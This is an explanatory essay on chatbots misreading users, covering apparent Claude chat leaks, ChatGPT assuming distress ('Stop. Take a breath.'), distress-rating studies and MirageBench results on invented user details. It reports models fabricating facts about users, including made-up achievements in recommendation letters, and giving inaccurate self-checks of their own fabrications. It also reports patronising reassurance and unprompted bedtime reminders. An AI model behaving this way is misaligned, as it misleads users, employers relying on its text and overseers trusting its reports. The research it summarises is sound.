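Many people first thought Claude was showing them other users' messages. The LessWrong post's author suspected this too, but later decided that the model was filling in what looked like an unfinished prompt. In *Exploring the "Dario and Amanda" Prompt*, Alec Armbruster considered whether a related message had exposed private chat logs from Anthropic employees and judged that the text was "almost certainly" made up.

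If the model was continuing an unfinished text, its replies should fit the user's exact characters. When the blogger sent a file header ending in "layout: post", some replies began with "_id:" or "_title:", turning the last word into "post_id" or "post_title". Small changes to the message should also steer the reply. On LessWrong, "see the math proof below" produced proofs and "see the story below" produced stories. When people asked Claude why it had written a passage, its replies consistently attributed the passage to their own prompt. This also fits the continuation explanation, but it is weaker evidence because the model generated those answers too.

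Memory would explain why the replies to Nicholls were so personal. If it does, names and projects from the user's saved notes should appear in replies when memory is on and disappear when it is off. Nicholls's replies were full of their papers, colleagues and brother, while the blogger, whose API calls had no memory, got stories about cartographers. The direct test would be to compare counts with memory on and off in the same account, but Nicholls did not report this. Memory can't be what triggers the behaviour, because it also happened without memory.

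These two explanations are compatible. The father's name and profession could have come from memory and the published facts about him from pretraining, while the unfinished message left the model to fill in the rest. Nicholls notes that half the biography could have come from Wikipedia.

The evidence strongly favours continuation over a leak. Leaked replies should contain real people's messages, in varied styles and unrelated to the person reading them. It would take an extraordinary coincidence for a stranger's chat to contain a biography of Nicholls's father, or for a stranger's message to begin with exactly the characters needed to complete the blogger's last word. Nicholls also noticed that the supposed users kept writing in Claude's own style, with favourite words such as "load-bearing" and "genuinely", though one LessWrong commenter found the text more human than usual. Nicholls says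 they cannot disprove a leak but thinks it vanishingly unlikely. None of these accounts includes a reply traced to another person's chat.

A model might also sometimes repeat text it memorised in training. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) prompted open models with markers from their chat templates and compared the outputs with the models' published training data. Many outputs were identical or very close to training examples. If Opus 5 did the same, a reply could contain words that a real person wrote, without any mix-up between live accounts. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic does not publish Claude's training data.

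### How a model can write the user's message

A chatbot can write the user's half of a conversation. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used this ability to produce training data.

A language model processes a chat as one long text. The software puts a marker before the user's message to show that the user is speaking. After the message, it adds a marker that ends the user's turn and another that opens the assistant's. The model then predicts the next token, adds it to the text, and repeats this until it produces an end marker. It normally starts predicting only after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so it writes a reply.

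Xu and colleagues gave Llama 3, an open model from Meta, only the marker that opens the user's turn. The text most likely to follow that marker is something a user would type, so the model wrote a question or request and then an end marker. When they added the markers for the assistant's turn, the model answered its own question. They repeated this with two sizes of Llama 3 and collected 4 million pairs of requests and answers. The smaller model wrote 3 million of the requests in about an hour and a half.

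An ordinary chatbot draws a reply from P(reply | user's message), while Magpie draws a message from P(user's message | a user is about to speak). The second distribution shows which messages the model treats as likely before any user has written one. With the larger Llama model, more than half of the generated messages were requests for information, followed by requests for creative writing, advice, planning and mathematics. When a system prompt described a mathematics assistant, the generated messages were about mathematics. Saved notes about Nicholls's research seem to have had much the same effect on the user message Claude imagined.

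Xu and colleagues deliberately left the user's turn open, so Magpie does not explain why Opus 5 wrote as the user. In the Claude case, the software had presumably closed the turn as usual, and the model continued as though it were still open. The blogger twice saw the reverse mistake, in which the model invented a turn boundary inside its own reply. In one of these runs, it wrote a message from someone learning to make mooncakes for an 84-year-old grandmother, and the message broke off at "Am I". The model then reasoned that the user was probably going to ask "Am I being ridiculous?" and gave sound advice about the dough.

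Xu and colleagues also did not settle how models learn to do this. Developers often train chat models to predict only the assistant's replies, not the user's words, yet the method worked on models trained that way. The researchers suggest that these models retain an implicit memory of what requests are like, but leave the question for later research. They also did not test whether the same learned patterns affect a model's reply when a real user sends it one word.

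When given almost no input, a model may produce text that reflects the model more than its users. In Kwon and Zou's 256,000 samples, over half of the text from OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models was about programming or mathematics, while Llama tended towards literature and DeepSeek produced more religious text than the others. Chat training seems to narrow the range of topics. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) drew 50 replies to each of eight vague prompts and found that a chat-trained model covered far fewer topics than the same model before that training.

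Opus 5 often wrote about maps. A word beginning with "cartograph" appeared in the first line of 14 of the blogger's first 160 replies. On LessWrong, people noticed many invented users with delusions, eating disorders or plans to get round Claude's rules, and some took this as a trace of safety training. But several had posted only their most striking results, and their prompts also influenced the replies. Zvi Mowshowitz makes this last point in *AI #179 Part 2* (2026) about messages addressed to "Dario and Amanda", presumably Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Amanda Askell, who worked on its constitution. Such an opening already suggests a confession or a complaint, so it can't show what the model would write with no information about the user.

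## Treating the user as upset

Many messages contain no sign of how the user feels. If someone asks about train times and the chatbot's reply begins "I can hear how overwhelmed you are", the chatbot has assumed an emotion that the message didn't express.

A chatbot can imply that a user is upset without saying so. "Take a breath" makes sense only if the user is worked up, and "you're not broken" only if they fear they might be. Grice's maxim of relevance helps explain why a denial like the second can hurt. People rarely deny something without a reason, so the user will look for one and may conclude that something in their own message prompted the denial.

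A chatbot can reasonably respond to a feeling the user has expressed. If someone writes "I'm dreading the dentist, how do I move my appointment?", the reply can mention the dread because the user did. Earlier messages about sleepless nights would also support a kind word, even if the user never named a feeling. Without such evidence, a chatbot can still be polite. A rough test is whether the sentence would still be true and worth writing if the user felt nothing in particular. "Happy to help with that" passes, but "I know how frightening this is" fails because it assumes the user is afraid.

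Treating a user as upset differs from flattery, which is about the user's merits, and from excessive agreement, which is about their opinions. Calling a weak business plan brilliant attributes no feeling to the person who wrote it, and telling a calm user to stop spiralling isn't flattery. But a single sentence, such as "You're not broken", can both attribute a worry to the user and protect their self-image. Hong, Choi and colleagues (2025) argue in *MATE*, a study of empathy over longer conversations, that empathy and this kind of sycophancy can both involve affirmation and encouragement, and that the difference is whether the context supports the response.

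### "Stop. Take a breath."

The best-documented case concerns ChatGPT in the winter of 2025–26. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to recognise distress better, after working with more than 170 mental health experts, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). The update addressed a real need. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that about 0.07% of users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be roughly 560,000 of the 800 million weekly users mentioned in TechRadar's *ChatGPT 5.2 branded a ‘step backwards’ by disappointed early users*. But the signs appeared in only about 0.01% of messages. These figures exclude ordinary sadness and worry, which are much more common.

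GPT-5.2 followed on 11 December. MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 for ChatGPT Users a Week After Declaring 'Code Red'* (2025) said users could expect a warmer and more conversational tone. Some early users disagreed. TechRadar quoted a popular Reddit comment that called the model "Too corporate, too 'safe'", but cautioned that the people complaining might be a vocal minority.

Users also complained that ChatGPT kept trying to calm people who were already calm. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor* reported that Reddit users felt "infantilized" when they wanted information and the model treated them as if they were panicking, telling them to "take a breath" or "stop spiraling". Some cancelled their subscriptions. Hall's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant update to make ChatGPT less ‘cringe’* reported that the formulaic replies became a source of memes.

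A complaint on OpenAI's community forum, *Overcorrection in v5.2 is abusive*, shows how the problem could develop over several conversations. The writer had told ChatGPT that doctors once blamed a difficult physical problem on mental illness. After that, ChatGPT began saying "you're not crazy" in about half of similar situations, and the writer took the repetition to imply the opposite. When the writer asked it to stop, it promised never to mention their mental state again. This was also wrong, because the writer liked discussing feelings and objected only to the phrase.

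This is one person's recollection, without transcripts. The first "you're not crazy" was a natural reassurance, since the writer had described being disbelieved. But ChatGPT then assumed the writer was still worried, and kept repeating the reassurance in new situations where the writer had expressed no such worry.

OpenAI adjusted the tone in two steps. On 10 February 2026, it updated GPT-5.2 Instant, the version that answers without separate reasoning steps, to make its tone more measured and better suited to the context. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the update "Not a huge change", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality*. On 3 March, the company replaced the model.

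OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), conceded that the older model could come across as "cringe", either by being overbearing or by making "unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions". It said the new model would cut back on phrases like "Stop. Take a breath." Developers rarely describe this fault so plainly in their own products. The announcement doesn't give a cause. The October training is an obvious possible cause because of its timing, but nothing else here connects it to the fault.

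### Eight words about San Francisco

OpenAI illustrated the change with a question, "why can't i find love in san francisco", and a reply from each model. The question implies that the user wants love and hasn't found it, so some disappointment is a fair guess. But a reader can't tell from it whether the user is lonely, amused, or mainly annoyed with the city.

GPT-5.2 Instant began its reply, "First of all — you're not broken, and it's not just you." The first half answers a fear the user had not mentioned. The second half is easier to defend because it is a claim about other people's experience, and the reply supports it with reasons: a surplus of men in some age groups, long working hours, people who expect to move away within 18 months, too much choice on dating apps, and high standards. Accurate or not, these reasons are about San Francisco, which the user had asked about.

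The reply then lists what is "often" going on when people make this complaint, such as choosing emotionally unavailable partners or having too narrow a social circle. Offering these as possibilities is reasonable, but the reply follows them with "None of those mean you're unlovable", a second denial, harsher than the first. It then poses a "Brutally Honest Question" about whether the user can't find love or is merely surrounded by people who aren't wired for the kind they want. The model waits until the end to ask for the user's age range, the sort of relationship they want, and what keeps going wrong.

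GPT-5.3 Instant's reply began with the statement that many people struggle with dating in San Francisco, including smart and attractive ones, and that it's "not usually because there's something wrong with them". OpenAI says this "jumps straight into the answer" without the unhelpful opening. It is an improvement, since the sentence no longer tells this particular user what they are not. But it is still reassurance, with "them" in place of "you". Further down, the reply describes dating in the city as harder for "high-quality people", adds the heading "You might not be the problem", and later calls the difficulty "Not a personal failure". By a rough count, it contains about as much reassurance as the old reply, and more flattery.

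The response also makes bolder claims about the user's life. It says that "Based on how you talk about relationships", the user tends to want authenticity, emotional connection, respect and depth, but the displayed conversation contains only eight words from the user about relationships. It adds, "You're actually moving to New York soon", though the displayed question doesn't mention New York or a move. OpenAI doesn't say whether ChatGPT's memory supplied the plan. If it did, the remark was well founded and perhaps useful. If the plan had no source, ChatGPT made it up in an example OpenAI published to showcase a model that assumes less.

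Both replies end by asking what keeps going wrong, but the new one first states what the user wants from a relationship and where they are moving. In this example, GPT-5.3 Instant's opening line is better, but its reply may be less accurate. A single example chosen by the developer doesn't show how either model usually behaves.

### What OpenAI measured

The announcement reports that on questions in areas such as medicine, law and finance, the new model's hallucination rate was 26.8% lower than that of earlier models when it used the web and 19.7% lower when it did not. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, the reductions were 22.5% and 9.6%. The announcement gives no corresponding figure for tone. OpenAI said that problems of this kind don't always show up in benchmarks, and listed tone among the things it was still working on.

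OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), a safety report published a day earlier, covers emotional conversations but tests for a different fault. Simulated users held long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and OpenAI measured the share of the model's messages that complied with its safety policies. From GPT-5.2 Instant to GPT-5.3 Instant, the mental health score fell from 1.000 to 0.985, and the emotional reliance score rose from 0.952 to 0.992. The self-harm score also fell, though OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable self-harm responses when it tried the model with real users. A model could presumably do well on all of these tests even if it told every user to take a breath.

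The problem would be fairly simple to measure directly. Researchers could give both models a few hundred calm questions, then have people who don't know which model wrote each reply count the replies that attribute a feeling to the user. OpenAI published no such test, so its claim to have reduced the problem rests on user feedback and its own examples.

Evidence from users afterwards is limited. One forum post, *GPT-5.3 Instant — Sycophantic Contradiction*, describes a model that sounded friendly but still misread what the writer meant. When the writer qualified a claim with words such as "in certain cases", the model would call it only half right and point out the limitation the writer had already included. The complaint is about intent rather than emotion, and again comes from one person, but it suggests that a smoother tone can leave the underlying misreading in place. By June 2026 the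 default model was GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI had also updated to be more conversational (Mirchandani, 2026, *OpenAI just made GPT-5.5 Instant more fun to talk to*).

### Finding emotion where people find none

Two studies from 2026 compared how models and people read emotion. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, April 2026) used 2,000 Reddit comments that three to five people had each labelled with any of 27 emotions or "neutral". Four models then labelled the same comments, 40 times per comment, and the study compared how often models and people used each label. The table gives some of the differences in percentage points. A plus sign means the model used the label more than people did.

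| Label | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | −12.2 | −3.8 | −14.3 | +16.1 |
| Disapproval | +18.2 | +15.6 | +27.0 | +2.0 |
| Amusement | +9.7 | +15.3 | +9.0 | +2.1 |
| Sadness | +2.0 | +1.9 | +1.9 | −0.4 |
| Fear | +0.6 | +1.0 | +2.0 | −0.1 |
| Nervousness | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.6 | −0.6 |

GPT-5.4-mini and Llama 3.1 8B were clearly less likely than people to label a comment neutral, while Qwen3-8B was more likely to. In place of neutral, the first two mostly chose disapproval, and sometimes amusement. They chose sadness and fear only slightly more often than people did, but both labels are probably rare, so a small difference in percentage points could still be a large proportional increase. This is some evidence that certain models detect emotion where people see none, but much weaker evidence that they detect distress.

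The plus figures also need some discounting, because GPT-5.4-mini evidently attached more labels to each comment, which inflates every surplus. The human shares for each comment add up to 100%. If the model's shares did too, the differences across all 28 labels would add up to zero, but they add up to about +57 points. The extra labels can't explain the shortfall in "neutral".

Inoshita and colleagues found that models agreed with people most on emotions marked by particular words, such as "thank" for gratitude, and least on emotions that a reader has to infer from the situation. Models may therefore struggle with short messages, which often lack such words and give little context.

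Labelling is only indirect evidence about replies, though. Asking the model which emotions the text expressed may have encouraged it to find some. The comments were also addressed to other people on Reddit, not to the model. And a label doesn't determine a reply. A model could label a message "sadness" and simply answer the question, or label it "neutral" and still tell the user to breathe. Similarly, Su and Cardie found that with ambiguous questions, models' judgements had almost no effect on their answers.

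### Judging distress from a post

Distress is closer to what ChatGPT's users complained about. In August, Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026) collected 9,587 judgements from 321 people on 1,198 Reddit posts for *Whose Assessment of Distress?*. The posts came from forums for men, women, non-binary people, veterans, mothers and fathers. People from the relevant group, who knew which forum a post came from, rated its author's distress as none, mild, or moderate and above. Raters from outside the group saw only the text, and the models saw only the text and the rating instructions.

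The table shows how often the outsiders and the models differed from the group's own verdict, rounded to whole percentages.

| Who judged | Rated distress too high | Rated distress too low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People outside the group | 18% | 19% |
| Olmo-3 | 42% | 4% |
| Ministral-3 | 33% | 7% |
| Qwen3 | 23% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 9% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 19% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 10% | 34% |

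The first row matters most for short messages. The outsiders had no more context than the models and misjudged plenty of posts, but their mistakes went in both directions about equally. Missing context alone does not make a reader assume that people are upset. The three open-weight models, however, leaned toward that assumption.

On posts where the group saw no distress or only mild distress, the open models were right 31% to 44% of the time, and most of their errors were ratings that were too high. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also rated such posts too high, even though GPT-5's errors balanced out over the whole set. Part of this comes from the scale, because a post with no distress can't be rated too low. Claude Opus 4, however, rated these posts too low slightly more often than too high, 21% against 16%. Its weakness was missing distress that the groups did see.

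Aquilina and colleagues deliberately chose many posts with emotional language, so the errors look more common than they would be in ordinary use. They also checked 240 posts drawn at random. The open models' accuracy on the milder posts rose to 54%, but overrating was still their main error. All the proprietary models in the study date from 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about the chatbots of late 2026.

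To see how the mistakes arose, the researchers examined the written reasoning of two open models on 37 posts. When the models rated distress too high, one of two patterns that stood out was a focus on a striking phrase. A man asked how others with high incomes and no family felt, and added, "Honestly, I lost all hope." Both models rated his distress as moderate or above. Qwen3's reasoning treated the phrase as explicit hopelessness that nothing in the post softened, and gave little weight to the fact that he was asking a forum how others felt. However, the rating instructions listed explicit hopelessness as a sign of at least moderate distress, so a person who took them literally might have given the same rating.

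The other pattern was inferring, without evidence in the post, that a feeling was disrupting someone's life. One person described an "existential crisis" because partners said they didn't feel needed. The group rated the distress as mild. Qwen3 interpreted the phrase as a sign of worthlessness and the partners' remark as a sign of damaged relationships, and rated the distress as moderate or above. After seeing examples of how the group rated other posts, it changed its rating to mild, noting that the writer was looking for solutions.

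Extra context didn't always help. A veteran who felt guilty about a disability rating mentioned "icky thoughts". Qwen3 at first took this for suicidal thinking and rated the post's distress above mild, which was the group's verdict. With the examples, it rated the post as showing no distress. Aquilina and colleagues treat all this as exploratory, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer.

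People who share a background with the writer can also notice distress that outsiders miss. When a pregnant woman joked that her baby would burst out of her as in the film *Alien*, other mothers rated her distress as moderate or above, while outsiders saw none. A rule that chatbots should respond only to feelings the user names would therefore be too strict.

### Comfort that would fit anyone

Users who describe their feelings can still get a poor response. Hong and colleagues had 82 young Korean adults discuss 33 personal questions with GPT-4o, moving from shallow to deep over three stages of about 15 minutes. The model also answered the questions, playing a partner whose personality was similar to the participant's, opposite to it, or neutral.

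In the first study, with 29 participants, GPT-4o used its ordinary style. One participant said that staying at home during the pandemic had made them quite depressed and that the time off afterwards was hard too. The model replied that they had been through "quite a range of experiences" and a lot overall, said it was glad they were enjoying their club activities, and asked whether to move on to the next question. Another participant complained that the model was "picking keywords" and returning generic statements of empathy.

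That reply failed because it would have fit almost any sad story. It didn't assume an emotion, since the participant had named the feeling. "You're not broken" has a similar fault because the model can write it without using anything the user said. It comes across as presumptuous to a user who has disclosed nothing and hollow to one who has disclosed a lot.

In the second study, with 53 new participants, the researchers had the model criticise and rewrite each reply before sending it. The rewrites were meant to sound more natural and to offer empathy only when the user's concern fitted the model's assigned personality. Formal language almost vanished, and after the first stage people felt closer to the model than those in the first study had. By the third stage, that difference was no longer statistically significant. One participant now called the model "almost too inhumanly positive", and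 among those whose chatbot partner resembled them, 10 of 16 found it too agreeable, compared with 1 of 13 in the first study.

The two studies used different people, and the rewriting instructions combined several changes, so it isn't clear which change caused the excess. Still, the result is relevant to a developer that has just made its chatbot sound more natural. Rewriting the reply about San Francisco removed a clumsy opening but also added a paragraph about high-quality people.

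### Homework, cancer and a death

Suppose a student has spent half an hour on simultaneous equations with a chatbot and then types "I can't do this anymore". The phrase alone could express despair, and a chatbot that ignores the context would treat it that way. After half an hour of algebra, though, "this" by far most likely means the homework, and frustration is a fair inference. An offer to show the next step or stop for the day suits the student whether they are frustrated or bored, while telling them "You're feeling hopeless" is wrong in either case.

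But the worse reading is still possible in a conversation about algebra, and missing it could be a far more serious mistake. The chatbot can ask, "Do you mean the homework, or is it more than that?" The user can answer in a second, and the question doesn't assume how they feel. If the same words open a new chat, "this" has no homework to refer to, and the chatbot should ask what the user means first.

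A blunt medical question, such as "stage 4 pancreatic cancer survival", could come from a patient, a patient's daughter, a nursing student or a novelist. Replying "I'm so sorry you're facing this" would attribute both a diagnosis and a feeling to the user. "Has anyone tried CBT for panic attacks?" counts as no distress under the rating instructions that Aquilina and colleagues used, because asking about a condition is not the same as reporting a feeling. Bluntness doesn't show how the user feels either, since people type search terms this way out of habit and frightened people can be terse. The chatbot can be considerate to any of these users by giving the figures plainly, explaining what they depend on, and offering more detail if the question is about the user or someone close to them.

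The message "My dad died this morning" doesn't state a feeling. A chatbot that recognized distress only when users stated it would find none here, but replying with a list of forms to fill in would be inappropriate. The chatbot should say "I'm sorry about your dad" because convention calls for condolences after a death, whatever the user feels. "You must be devastated" assumes too much, since the user may be numb, or relieved after a long illness, or may not have spoken to their father in twenty years. After the condolence, the chatbot can ask whether they want help with arrangements or would rather talk.

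"My great-grandfather died at the Somme" reports a death too, and the person who sends it probably wants help finding his service record.

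## Inventing or misapplying facts about the user

When a chatbot tells a user "I'm sorry about your dad," it is responding to something the user wrote. If it adds "I know how close the two of you were," but the user never described the relationship, it is inventing a backstory. The remark is invented even if it happens to be true, because nothing the model received supports it.

### Telling invention from other mistakes

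*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) describes a fictional user, Alex Chen, who has told a chatbot three things. Chen works as a software engineer at a startup in Seattle, went rock climbing last weekend and loved it, and has a cat named Pixel that knocked over a coffee this morning. A chatbot that knew only this could produce any of the following.

| What the chatbot writes | What it is |
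| --- | --- |
| "You must miss your old job in teaching" | An invented backstory, because Chen said nothing about an earlier job |
| "Your apartment has a modern and functional design" | A stereotype about software engineers |
| "You seem to enjoy being active" | A reasonable inference, one step from the climbing |
| "Seattle is the capital of Washington State" | An error about the world (the capital is Olympia) |
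| A climbing metaphor in a eulogy for Chen's grandmother | A true fact used where it does not belong |

Only Chen and people who know Chen can say whether Chen ever had a teaching job, while anyone with an atlas can correct the error about the capital.

A stereotype has some evidence behind it, but the evidence is about a group. If many software engineers live in modern apartments, the remark will be right more often than a random guess. It becomes over-interpretation when the chatbot describes Chen's home as though Chen had mentioned it.

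Stereotypes and reasonable inferences can be hard to tell apart. Sun and colleagues consider it reasonable to infer that a user "might be a night owl" from a message saying that it is 4 a.m. and the user has been watching anime all night. One late night is weak evidence of a habit, and the inference is reasonable mainly because of the word "might".

The climbing metaphor is a different kind of failure. Chen does climb and said so, but the chatbot wrongly treats the climbing as relevant to the eulogy. A chatbot can only misapply a fact it has, so products with memory are the most prone to this mistake.

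### Three facts and a made-up apartment

In August 2026, Sun and colleagues published MirageBench, a test of how often models go beyond what a user has revealed. It uses 150 fictional people, each with a profile of 15 attributes such as occupation, diet, pets and living situation. The models saw only three facts about each person, usually a job and a hobby or two. Fifty of the people fit a common stereotype, fifty defy one (such as Derek Park, a kindergarten teacher who knits and has just lifted 500 pounds), and fifty do neither.

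For each person, twelve models wrote a dating profile, planned a weekend in an unfamiliar city, wrote a convincing letter of recommendation, chose a $100 birthday present, described the person's home, and said what stresses the person most. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, then picked out all 143,616 claims about the users and sorted them into four classes. A grounded claim restates something the user revealed, and a reasonable claim is one common-sense step away from it. A stereotyped claim relies on what is typical of a group, and a fabricated claim has no support.

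A claim's truth did not affect its class. If Chen's hidden profile mentioned a minimalist apartment, a reply describing one would still contain a stereotype, because the model wrote it without access to the profile.

Sun and colleagues add the stereotyped and fabricated claims together and call the result over-inference:

over-inference rate = (stereotyped claims + fabricated claims) ÷ all claims about the user

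Of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 12,958 claims, 11.3% were stereotyped and 23.8% were fabricated, for a combined rate of 35.1%, or about 4,550 claims. Another 27.9% were grounded, and the remaining 37.0% were reasonable inferences. The table shows the results for all twelve models as percentages of each model's claims. The last column shows the combined rate each model found when it checked its own replies.

| Model | Stereotyped | Fabricated | Over-inference rate | Rate by the model's own check |
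| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.3 | 39.4 | 48.7 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10.7 | 34.7 | 45.4 | 40.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.1 | 38.0 | 45.1 | 20.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10.3 | 34.3 | 44.6 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 11.8 | 32.7 | 44.5 | 45.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12.5 | 30.6 | 43.1 | 58.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.8 | 28.3 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 12.2 | 28.0 | 40.2 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.4 | 29.0 | 38.5 | 46.4 |
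| GPT-5.4 nano | 8.6 | 29.0 | 37.6 | 49.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.7 | 24.7 | 35.4 | 41.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.3 | 23.8 | 35.1 | 43.2 |

The average over-inference rate was 41.6%, and fabrication was about three times as common as stereotyping. But the rate was higher for people who fit a stereotype (44.8%) than for people who defied one (37.0%), and this was true of all twelve models. A fact like Park's 500-pound lift probably keeps models from making some of the usual assumptions about kindergarten teachers.

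The classification seems fairly reliable. A human annotator classified 400 of the claims without seeing the judging model's answers, and the annotator's labels matched the model's 95% of the time on whether a claim was over-inference. However, Sun and colleagues used only one annotator and did not repeat the judging with a different model. The judging model was also the successor to Claude Opus 4.6, which came second, and that is a reason not to make much of small differences near the bottom of the table.

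### Why 41.6% is not a rate for ordinary chat

Every MirageBench task asks the chatbot, in some form, to describe the user, which an ordinary question about train times does not. The system prompt told the models to "Be specific and personalized", and one request was to describe what the model thinks the user's home looks like. Nobody who knows only the user's job, one hobby and that they have a cat can answer that without making something up, and the user knows this.

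The over-inference rate varied widely by task. It was 57.8% for the home (59% in the study's summary), 48.2% for the letter of recommendation, about 39% each for sources of stress and the weekend plan, 28.5% for the dating profile and 27.0% for the birthday present. The average would have been much lower if Sun and colleagues had chosen six tasks like the birthday present, so the order of the tasks is more informative. Models make up more when the three facts have less bearing on the request. For the birthday present, a model can use the fact that Chen climbs to suggest a chalk bag.

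The scoring was also strict. Hedged guesses counted, so "your apartment probably has a modern, functional design" was scored as a stereotype. Claims implied by the request itself also counted, such as that somebody who asks for a weekend itinerary is planning a trip. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the rate is therefore an upper bound for tasks that presuppose a lot.

The letter of recommendation is the most troubling result because an employer may rely on it, whereas a wrong guess about someone's curtains is harmless when they asked for a guess. Fabricated claims made up 40.4% of what the models wrote about the user in the letter, including that the person had mentored junior colleagues. The models would have served the user better by leaving blanks for real achievements or asking what those achievements were.

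When Sun and colleagues asked the same models to list what they could reasonably infer from the three facts, and to label each item as stated or inferred, the judging model found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the items incorrect. That request steers a model towards safe claims, so the comparison with letter-writing isn't quite fair. Still, the difference resembles the gap Su and Cardie found between recognising an ambiguous question and acting on it.

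### Asking a model to check itself

After each task, the model that wrote the reply sorted its own claims into the four classes. These self-assessments were a poor way to choose between models. Qwen3-8B classed only 13% of its claims as unsupported but had the highest rate in the table. Kimi K2.5 classed the largest share of its claims as unsupported, 58.2%, but its rate was in the middle.

Across the twelve models, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.60, where −1 means that one ranking exactly reverses the other and 0 means they are unrelated. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so there may be no real relationship. The result is reason enough for a buyer not to trust a model just because it reports few inventions, but it doesn't show that such models are generally worse. The most likely explanation, which Sun and colleagues also suggest,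 is that some models apply the word "reasonable" far more generously than others. The models also counted claims differently. GPT-5.5 found about 34 in each of its replies, while the judging model found 12.

A model's own check was more useful for comparing that model's replies with each other. Sun and colleagues measured how often the check found a higher share of unsupported claims in a reply from the worse half than in one from the better half. Guessing would give 50%. The figure ranged from 58% for Qwen3-8B to 83% for Qwen3.6 Plus, and nine of the twelve models reached at least 74%. So a developer could use a model's check to decide which of its replies to review first.

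### "Go to sleep" at half past eight in the morning

In the spring of 2026, many people complained that Claude kept telling them to go to bed. A chatbot that tells someone to rest is assuming that it is late, or at least that the person is tired. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session*, found reports from hundreds of people on Reddit going back months. One user had received the message "Now go to sleep again. Again. For the THIRD time tonight". Some people found the reminders thoughtful and others annoying, partly because Claude often got the time wrong. One wrote that it "often does it at like 8:30 in the morning" and suggests continuing in the morning.

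These reports show that the behaviour was common enough for many people to notice, but they cannot be used to calculate how often it happened. Some of the reminders may have been reasonable, for example if the user had said that it was 2 a.m. and they had work the next day. The message at 8:30 is a clearer mistake, because the chatbot guessed the time without evidence and was wrong.

Sam McAllister, who works at Anthropic, called the behaviour a "Bit of a character tic" and said the company hoped to fix it in future models. That describes the problem without explaining it. Several explanations have circulated, none of them with much evidence:

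- **Wellbeing.** Some users thought Anthropic had added the reminders to look after them. McAllister's remark counts against a deliberate feature, since a company would hardly call a feature a tic and hope to fix it. The reminders could still be a side effect of training Claude to care about users.
- **Saving computing power.** Others suspected that Anthropic wanted shorter sessions. Quiroz-Gutierrez thinks both this and the wellbeing theory unlikely because Claude isn't told about a user's usage, and notes that Anthropic had just arranged for much more computing capacity. But Claude can see how long the current conversation is, so the point about usage is weaker than it looks.
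- **Training data.** Jan Liphardt, a bioengineering professor at Stanford, suggested that the model repeats phrases that people use in similar situations in its training text. This is plausible, but other chatbots have learned from much the same books, and it doesn't explain why the complaints were about Claude.
- **The system prompt.** Leo Derikiants, who runs an independent AI research lab, thought that hidden instructions might influence the reminders. If so, they should disappear when a programmer uses the model without those instructions.
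- **A full context window.** Derikiants also suggested that a model might start winding up when a conversation approaches the limit of what it can take in. The reminders should then cluster near the end of very long chats.

Chatbots can get the hour wrong in these reminders because a language model has no clock. Unless the software supplies the time or the user mentions it, the model can only infer it from the conversation, and a long stretch of work may look much the same in the morning as at midnight. The chatbot could instead write "If it's late where you are, this can wait until tomorrow", which is just as kind and doesn't assume the time.

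### How memory fills the gap in a short request

A chatbot that remembers earlier chats can often work out what a short message means. If a user who has mentioned a peanut allergy asks for "a quick snack", the chatbot should suggest one without peanuts. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes filling such gaps as a large part of the appeal of assistants with memory.

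Memory could also explain the move to New York in OpenAI's example and the name in the biography of a late father described in *What Claude Saw Below*.

The difficulty is that a remembered fact can make a reading more likely without making it right. Feng and colleagues put this as a formula:

P(intent | message, memory) ∝ P(message | intent, memory) × P(intent | memory)

The last term is how likely the user is to want something, given the information the product has stored about them. The term before it is how likely a user who wanted that is to type these words. A good interpretation needs a high value for both.

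Feng and colleagues give the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for audio to help them sleep. A memory system that looks for notes on similar subjects will find the one about music, and the model may then recommend fast tracks. Lively music is a good guess from the memory alone, but someone who wanted it would almost never ask for help sleeping, so the model should reject that interpretation.

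The same reasoning applies to the one-word message "resigned". In the invented figures used earlier, 15% of the people who send it have just left a job, 60% want a definition and 25% are asking about the news. Suppose the product has a note that this user was unhappy with their manager, and that such a note is five times as common among senders who have just left a job as among the rest. The weight of the job reading rises from 15 to 75, against 85 for the other two together, so its probability becomes 75 ÷ 160, or about 47%. It is now sensible to ask about the user's job, but not safe to congratulate them on leaving, because they are still slightly more likely to mean something else.

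A model can also store details it has made up about a user. In a small pilot, Sun and colleagues had models keep notes on two fictional users over eight rounds of conversation. By the end, GPT-5.5 had recorded an average of 125 inferred attributes per user, up from 18.5 after the first round, while GPT-5.4 nano's average had risen only from 14.5 to 15. In one case, GPT-5.5 inferred early on that a user had an "urban professional lifestyle" and kept the note after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time.

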